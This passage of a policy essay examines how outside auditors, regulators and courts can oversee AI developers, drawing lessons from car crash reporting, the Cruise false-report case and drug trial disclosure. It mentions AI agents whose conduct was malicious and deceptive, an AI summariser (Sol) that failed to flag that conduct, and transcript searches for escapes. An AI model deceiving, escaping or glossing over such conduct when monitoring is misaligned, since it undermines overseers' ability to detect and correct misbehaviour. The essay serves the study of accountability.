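Auditors can often get this kind of access without taking the developer's secrets with them. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Financial auditors and companies considering a takeover already do something similar. However, the rest of the team can't check conclusions based on evidence they haven't seen.

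They also suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse records that are too sensitive to share. But METR found that Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and one of Sol's summaries failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. An auditor who is given only the summary should at least be able to check a few randomly chosen passages against the original records.

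Another method protects both sides' secrets. The developer loads the model into a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't normally read. The auditor sends in encrypted test questions, and only the scores come out. The developer doesn't learn the questions, so it can't train the model to pass them, and the auditor never gets the weights. A hash of the weights can confirm that the model in the enclave is the one the developer sells. The method suits tests with a clear score, but large models are difficult and expensive to run in an enclave. It would also do little to explain why an agent misbehaved, because an investigator has to read the transcripts and decide what to look at next.

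### When an authority questions the auditor

External auditors can't compel disclosure, but they can be subpoenaed themselves. When the FTC sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, CBS News cited an Axios report that the agency would later send subpoenas to outside organisations too. The report did not name them, but METR is an obvious candidate because the agency already planned to question it.

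Most of METR's evidence came from OpenAI, which the FTC can ask directly. METR also has a few records the agency might want from a source other than OpenAI, such as its private report, interview notes and correspondence about redactions. The FTC could compare the private report with the published one to see what OpenAI had kept from the public. It could also check whether OpenAI had given the agency the same account it gave METR. METR's staff could testify about what they asked for and did not get.

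A developer could not count on a special privilege to protect an auditor's working papers. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the tax authorities demanded an accounting firm's working papers on Amerada Hess, an oil company. The firm argued that clients would stop being frank with auditors if the government could read the auditors' files. The Supreme Court refused to create a privilege, because an independent auditor owes its main duty to investors and the public. It also doubted that clients would hold back much, since a company that hid information from its auditor would risk losing a clean audit opinion.

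That last reason doesn't apply to AI evaluations. OpenAI did not need METR's opinion to stay in business and could have kept the investigators out. If developers expect that whatever they show an evaluator will reach the FTC, they may limit evaluators to narrower questions and shorter visits, or hire consultants through their lawyers in the hope of keeping the work privileged. Evaluators might also write less down.

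METR was already worried about discouraging developers before the FTC's interest became public. It says in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it knew a harsh report might make them less willing to invite outsiders in after a serious incident. These concerns affected some of its judgments during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. It also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on a draft. Readers can't tell which judgments were affected. The threat of a subpoena adds to the pressure on METR not to discourage developers.

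It is too early to know whether developers will become less open, and they have reasons to keep inviting outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic both turned to METR when their own accounts were under suspicion, and a company that stopped doing so would look as if it had something to hide. The FTC could limit any loss of openness by getting the transcripts from the developers and asking METR only for what the developers can't supply. A legal duty to allow outside investigation after a serious incident would do more, because a developer could no longer avoid the risk by refusing access.

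### Orders that bring an auditor in

An authority can also impose such a duty on one company at a time. In 2021 the FTC settled a case accusing Zoom, the video-call company, of overstating its encryption. The settlement requires an outside assessor approved by the FTC to assess Zoom's security every two years. Zoom must give the assessor relevant information that isn't privileged, and may not misrepresent material facts to the assessor. If the FTC's investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic end in settlements, similar terms would give an evaluator the rights that METR lacked.

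Such assessments can still be weak. An earlier FTC order required Facebook to have its privacy practices assessed. Its assessor, PwC, found them effective for the two years to February 2017, although Facebook had learned during that time that an app developer had passed data on millions of users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a judge in Highlands County to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing any new AI model without independent third-party safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026) quotes the motion's wording as "third-party approved safety guardrails". The motion is part of a consumer-protection suit that Florida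 filed in June. A federal judge returned the suit to state court earlier in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

Florida's argument relies heavily on OpenAI's statements. The state says in its motion that OpenAI admits to providing a service without fully knowing how it works, and that the company's leaders have asked governments to restrain the industry. Florida also cites the Hugging Face intrusion. Its more ordinary requests include barring OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida or misrepresenting its safety.

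If the judge granted Florida's main request, an outside reviewer could refuse approval until it had seen the evidence it wanted, which would give it at least as much leverage over OpenAI as an accountant has over a listed company. But the request will be hard to win. Florida is suing over harm to its consumers, and OpenAI can object that an order covering all its new models, including those it never sells, goes far beyond that harm. The judge would also have to decide who counts as independent and what standard a model must meet. Even the AI Office, which has expert staff, was still consulting in June on who counts as independent. An order that required outside testing before OpenAI released a new model in Florida would be easier to justify.

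Three days before the motion, OpenAI had announced that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place. It told reporters that it wanted to work with Florida and other states on industry-wide rules. The pause may have weakened Florida's claim that a temporary order was urgent, although OpenAI could end the pause at any time.

On 12 November, a group of non-profits asked a court in San Francisco to stop five AI developers from developing more advanced models. Court records still listed the motion as pending the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

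## What compulsory reporting has produced for vehicles and medicines

AI developers' reporting duties are less than two years old. Carmakers and drugmakers have had comparable duties for about two decades, which is long enough to see what companies submit, how often they break the rules and what happens when they do.

### Early-warning reports from carmakers

Congress passed the TREAD Act in October 2000, two months after Firestone recalled the tyres whose defect secret settlements had helped to hide. The Act was meant to give the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, claims data early enough to spot the next such defect. Since 2003 larger manufacturers have had to send it, every three months:

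- each claim or notice alleging that a defect caused a death or injury;
- the number of property-damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports (accounts of failures from dealers and company staff), by model, year and type of part;
- copies of the field reports that did not come from dealers.

Companies don't have to include their own test results in early-warning reports. Takata, whose airbag inflators could explode and spray metal at the driver, pleaded guilty in 2017 to giving carmakers false test data. Early-warning reports could reveal only the injuries that followed.

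NHTSA has used the reports to support investigations, usually alongside complaints that owners sent it directly. But the reports did not lead the agency to General Motors' faulty ignition switches. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2015 that GM had filed about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on the cars it later recalled. GM had sorted similar failures into different categories, so no single count looked alarming. One of the documents, a Wisconsin state trooper's report on a fatal crash, suggested that the ignition switch had stopped the airbags from inflating. NHTSA had that report by 2007 but decided that year not to open an investigation.

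GM had also failed to disclose its defect to NHTSA. It admitted this and forfeited $900 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. A year earlier, Toyota had paid $1.2 billion after admitting that it misled customers and the regulator about unintended acceleration, according to the department's *Justice Department Announces Criminal Charge Against Toyota Motor Corporation*. Both companies had to accept an independent monitor.

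Other companies sent incomplete data for years. In January 2015 Honda agreed to pay $70 million, partly for leaving out 1,729 claims and notices of deaths and injuries over 11 years. Fiat Chrysler agreed to a penalty of the same amount that December. The inspector general found that NHTSA did not verify the manufacturers' data, which helps explain why the omissions lasted so long.

Manufacturers and consumer groups also fought over who could see the reports. In 2003 NHTSA decided to publish data on deaths, injuries and property damage but to keep warranty claims, complaints and field reports confidential, because competitors could learn from them about a car's quality and costs. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued for more disclosure, while tyre makers argued that the TREAD Act made all of the data secret. A federal appeals court rejected the tyre makers' argument in 2008. By then NHTSA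 had reissued its rule with much the same split between public and confidential data. The public can therefore see how many injury claims involve a car, but not the warranty claims that might have revealed the fault sooner.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Early-warning reports are poorly suited to self-driving cars. *Supporting Statements Part A* (Roach, 2026), written on NHTSA's behalf, explains that they don't identify cars with automated systems, arrive only quarterly, and include a death only if someone has already alleged a defect. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. The agency listed one complaint and three social media reports, but no early-warning reports (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

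NHTSA therefore created a separate duty in 2021, the Standing General Order. It applies to companies that the agency names, 106 of them in May 2026. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least some of the time, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver watches the road. A crash counts if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has set these thresholds since June 2025:

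| Result of the crash | Level 2 system | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an inflated airbag, or an impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle that needs towing | No report for this alone | Report within five days |
| Only property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |

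The five days start when the company learns of an alleged crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. A carmaker therefore has less room for interpretation than an AI developer deciding whether an event is a "critical safety incident". A company that fails to report, or reports falsely, can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a limit of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

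Earlier versions of the order required reports of the most serious crashes within one day. Roach writes that the short deadline kept companies' staff on call at weekends, while NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. The agency now expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year, at a total labour cost of about $2.4 million, which is low for an industry of this size.

#### What companies may redact

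Companies can claim confidentiality for only three items: the version of the automated system, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. NHTSA states in the order that it intends to publish the rest and gives no assurance of secrecy, citing the *Argus Leader* ruling on confidential business information. The agency publishes the data every month.

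The narrative is the most informative of the three items, and Tesla long asked NHTSA to withhold its narratives. Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public* reports that when The Washington Post sued for Tesla's data, the company argued that competitors could use the data to judge how well each version of its software worked. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that a federal judge accepted this argument for the software and hardware versions and the narratives, but found that NHTSA had not shown what harm would come from revealing whether each car was operating within the conditions it was designed for.

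Narratives of Tesla's robotaxi crashes have nevertheless become public. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a remote human operator was driving in at least two of the crashes. One operator drove a car over a kerb into a metal fence. Readers who saw only the redacted versions would have assumed that the software was at fault.

#### How NHTSA has used the data

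The order is most useful for prompting investigations. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system after finding four reports of crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) shows that NHTSA asked for more data on 22 reported incidents in December 2025. By March 2026 the inquiry covered about 3.2 million vehicles and focused on whether the system detects when its visibility is poor and warns the driver, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The inquiry is now at a stage that typically precedes a recall, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

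The reports are much less useful for comparing companies. NHTSA's first summary, in 2022, attributed 273 of 392 Level 2 crashes to Tesla. But Tesla had far more such cars on the road than most competitors, and its cars send it crash data wirelessly, so it learns of crashes that other manufacturers may never hear about. The order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports alone. NHTSA rejected requests to add mileage in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), saying that the order was an early-warning tool and that investigators could ask for mileage later.

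NHTSA also declined to require reports of near misses or independent checks of what companies submit. Instead, it compares the reports with police records, news stories and complaints. These checks are worthwhile because the reports contain errors. NHTSA warns that some companies have put crashes in the wrong category of automation. In 2025 it began an audit of Tesla after noticing many reports submitted several months or more after the crashes (NHTSA, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

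Driverless cars can endanger lives without causing a crash as the order defines it. In July 2026 NHTSA warned developers of a "clear pattern" of the cars interfering with emergency services, for instance by blocking ambulances, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Later that month NHTSA made continued data reporting a condition of letting Zoox sell rides in robotaxis without manual controls, according to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*. A company that needs permission to operate has more reason to comply than one that risks only a fine.

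### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked but ran her over before stopping. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's staff described the crash to NHTSA by video call the next morning and did not mention the dragging. They tried to show a video, but technical problems kept the crucial part from playing, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. They gave the agency a full copy later that day. Cruise then filed the written report that the Standing General Order required. The form asked for details from before, during and after the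 crash, but Cruise's narrative ended before the car moved again. Its follow-up report on 11 October had the same omission. Cruise did not file a report that mentioned the dragging until 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licensed the cars, also met Cruise on 3 October. The department later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It obtained the full video on 13 October. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole recording. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded in January 2024 that staff had meant to let the video "speak for itself", and that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it. The connection can't explain why two written reports also left out the dragging. More than 100 employees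 had known about it before the morning meetings with regulators.

The consequences came from four authorities:

| Date | Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspension of its driverless permits |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty, and at least two years of extra reports and quarterly meetings |
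| November 2024 | US Attorney's Office | $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

Under the criminal agreement, Cruise admitted providing a false record to influence a federal investigation and had to set up a safety compliance programme. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if Cruise kept to the terms. They gave the company credit for publishing its internal investigation, dismissing the employees responsible and sharing some privileged documents.

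The fines totaled about $2.1 million, a trivial sum compared with the more than $10 billion that GM had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits did Cruise far more harm. It stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, according to Fortune (2024). Its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business. The injured woman reached a multimillion-dollar settlement with GM, according to The Bulletin's *Cruise admits to filing false report to sway federal probe*.

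NHTSA had the full video within a day, so the false reports hid the dragging only briefly. The duty to report still mattered because it made a misleading omission a punishable violation. The settlement with NHTSA also required Cruise to report information that the order doesn't cover, including its mileage by postcode, known traffic violations, software updates, and the safety measures it used to decide whether to expand. Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and corrected four of them.

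### Claims data that Waymo chose to share

Waymo, Google's sister company and the largest American robotaxi operator, has published more about its safety record than the law requires. It worked with Swiss Re, which insures other insurers and holds claims data on ordinary drivers, on *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024). The study compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles of driving without a human at the wheel with a benchmark for human drivers. The benchmark was based on more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles, adjusted for the areas where Waymo operates.

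| Type of claim | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | 92% |

Waymo also did better than a benchmark of newer cars with modern safety features, by 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries.

Liability claims have some advantages over crash reports. People have a financial reason to file them, insurers investigate them, and they reflect who was responsible. The researchers also had mileage, so they could calculate claim rates, which is not possible with the Standing General Order's data. The difference is also unlikely to be due to chance. Waymo had only two injury claims, and the upper 95% confidence limit for the true average is about seven, still far below 26.

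The study has limits, though. Employees of Waymo and Swiss Re wrote it, and outsiders can't check the individual claims. Some injury claims arrive years after a crash. A crash that a better driver would have avoided produces no liability claim against Waymo if nobody blames its car. The human benchmark covered all kinds of roads, while Waymo's cars mostly stayed off motorways. And 25 million miles is too few to measure the death rate, since American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles.

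The larger problem is that Waymo could choose whether to publish. A company with poor results would have little reason to commission such a study, and if it published nothing, outsiders could not distinguish it from a company that had never done the calculation. Regulators could get comparable figures for the whole industry by requiring every operator to report its mileage and liability claims.

### Trial results for medicines

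Drugmakers must give regulators extensive trial data to get a new drug approved, but for a long time doctors and patients saw only what companies and researchers chose to publish. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared journal articles with Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews of 74 trials. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and researchers published 37 of them. Of the other 36, researchers published only three as negative and 11 as if they were positive, and left 22 unpublished. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive, while the FDA had judged 51% positive.

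The company now called GlaxoSmithKline tested the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil and Seroxat, in three trials on depressed children and adolescents during the 1990s and early 2000s. None found a benefit on the main measures chosen in advance. In 1998 an internal company document recommended managing the release of the data to limit commercial harm, and called it "commercially unacceptable" to state that the drug had not been shown to work. In 2001 a journal article on one trial, Study 329, described the drug as effective and generally well tolerated. The other two trials remained unpublished while doctors continued to prescribe the drug to children. In 2003 British regulators warned against doing so, because the trials showed no benefit and a higher risk of suicidal behaviour.

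New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for consumer fraud in June 2004. The company settled within three months, paying $2.5 million and agreeing to post summaries of its trials online. Alabama and the FTC are now using a similar theory against AI developers, but New York's case was easier to make because the company had sold paroxetine to the patients at risk. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to promoting paroxetine for children, among other offences, as part of a $3 billion settlement covering several drugs. Independent researchers later reanalysed Study 329, which required the company's detailed reports and patient records because summaries alone would not have been enough. They found in 2015 that paroxetine had been no better than a placebo and had caused more serious harm than the original article suggested.

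#### A legal duty with little enforcement

A 2007 federal law requires the organisers of most drug and device trials beyond the earliest stage to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website. They have a year from when they finish collecting data on the main outcome, but can delay if regulators haven't yet approved the product. The law allows fines of $10,000 a day, since raised for inflation, and the government can withhold research grants.

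Compliance has been poor. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due under the law. Organisers had posted results for 64% of them, but only 41% on time. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial organisers, probably because they have staff whose job is to meet regulatory deadlines. In the European Union, which had similar rules but no effective penalties, Goldacre and colleagues (2018) found results for half of 7,274 trials. Commercial organisers had reported results for 68% of their trials, and non-commercial organisers for 11%.

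The FDA sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. By early 2025 it had sent only a handful and had fined no one, although in theory it could have imposed billions of dollars in fines. Warnings alone seem to work, since Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021) found that most organisers who received a preliminary letter then posted their results, usually within weeks. Sending more letters would therefore be the cheapest improvement, and the FDA could largely automate it because the website records when each result is due.

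Partial compliance has still been useful. When Turner and colleagues (2022) repeated their study for newer antidepressants, they found that journals had accurately reported about half of the negative trials, up from about a tenth. Journals had tightened their own rules over the same period, so the law doesn't explain all of the improvement. Registering a trial may matter as much as reporting its results, because it reveals that the trial exists. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found that 17 of 30 large heart-disease trials funded by one American institute showed a benefit before 2000, but only 2 of 25 did after researchers had to register their trials and main outcomes in advance. Other changes in medicine may explain part of that drop, but it suggests that researchers had a lot of freedom to pick a flattering outcome. AI developers could also register safety tests before running them.

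### Does compulsion discourage testing?

Polinsky and Shavell (2012) argue in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that a company that must disclose every bad result may decide not to look for any. They accept that mandatory disclosure is better for consumers once a company has the information. But companies may gather more information when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about bad news.

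Suppose a safety test costs a company $2 million and has a 20% chance of finding a danger. Disclosing a good result earns $3 million in extra sales, and disclosing a bad one costs $15 million. A company that doesn't test gains and loses nothing. If it can hide bad results, the expected value of testing, in millions, is:

0.8 × 3 − 2 = 0.4

The company tests. If it must disclose every result, the expected value is:

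0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 15 − 2 = −2.6

Now it is better off not testing, and nobody learns about the danger. The disclosure duty has produced no disclosures.

A duty to test removes that option. Testing and disclosing still costs the company $2.6 million on average, but the company will comply if it expects to lose more by breaking the law. If regulators catch one offender in ten, the fine must exceed $26 million. The government could instead pay companies at least $2.6 million to test. Either way, the law must specify how good the test has to be. Otherwise a company could run a weak test that costs $0.5 million and finds danger only 2% of the time. If customers can't tell that test from a better one, it is worth 0.98 × 3 − 0.02 × 15 − 0.5, or about $2.1 million, to the company, even with full disclosure.

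The example depends on several assumptions, and changing them can reverse the result:

- **Customers ignore silence.** If buyers avoided untested products, and this cost the company more than $2.6 million, it would test even under full disclosure.
- **The company can't fix the danger.** Suppose it could do so for $4 million before release and then earn the usual $3 million. Testing would be worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (3 − 4) − 2, or $0.2 million, so it would test voluntarily.
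- **Hidden results stay hidden.** If a bad result had more than about a 13% chance of coming out later and costing $15 million, testing would no longer pay even where the company could legally keep quiet. Subpoenas and lawsuits can therefore discourage testing too.
- **The company doesn't pay for the harm.** Polinsky and Shavell show that if it had to compensate every victim in full, whether or not it was careless, customers would have no reason to care about the risk. Mandatory and voluntary disclosure would then work equally well.

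#### The evidence

American chemical regulation comes closest to the example. Under a 1976 law, companies had to give the government any safety data they already had on a new chemical, but didn't have to run tests first. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that only about 15% of notices for new chemicals included health or safety test data. This is consistent with the argument that a duty to disclose discourages testing, but doesn't prove it. Some companies may have skipped the tests to save money, whether or not they had to disclose the results.

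Medicines show that a duty to test can work. Companies have kept running trials since 2007 because they can't get a new drug approved without them. Rewards have worked too. Since 1997 American law has offered companies six more months without generic competition if they study their drugs in children at the FDA's request, whether or not the drug works. Since 2003 the FDA has also been able to require many such studies. Together, these rules have added information about children to the labels of hundreds of drugs. If the argument is right, disclosure duties should most discourage optional studies, such as comparisons between a company's drug and a rival's.

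There is little sign that testing of automated vehicles has declined. Companies can't develop a self-driving car without driving it, and NHTSA expects about four new companies a year to come under its reporting order. The greater risk is that manufacturers of driver-assistance systems will collect less data from customers' cars, because a company has to report only the crashes it learns about. NHTSA limits this risk by counting lawsuits, complaints and news reports as ways a company can learn of a crash.

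Frontier developers need some tests to build a useful model, but they could more easily skip others, such as a search of old transcripts for escapes. Anthropic's July 2026 review was optional in this sense, and it led to federal demands for documents. The European rules reduce the risk that developers will skip tests by requiring those with the most advanced models to test them. California makes large developers follow their own safety frameworks, which leaves them more room to choose easy tests.

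Regulators can also let outsiders do the testing. People selling an older home in the United States must disclose any lead paint they know about. They don't have to test for it, but they must normally give the buyer ten days to arrange an inspection. If external evaluators had a similar right to test AI models, a developer would gain much less by choosing not to test its own.
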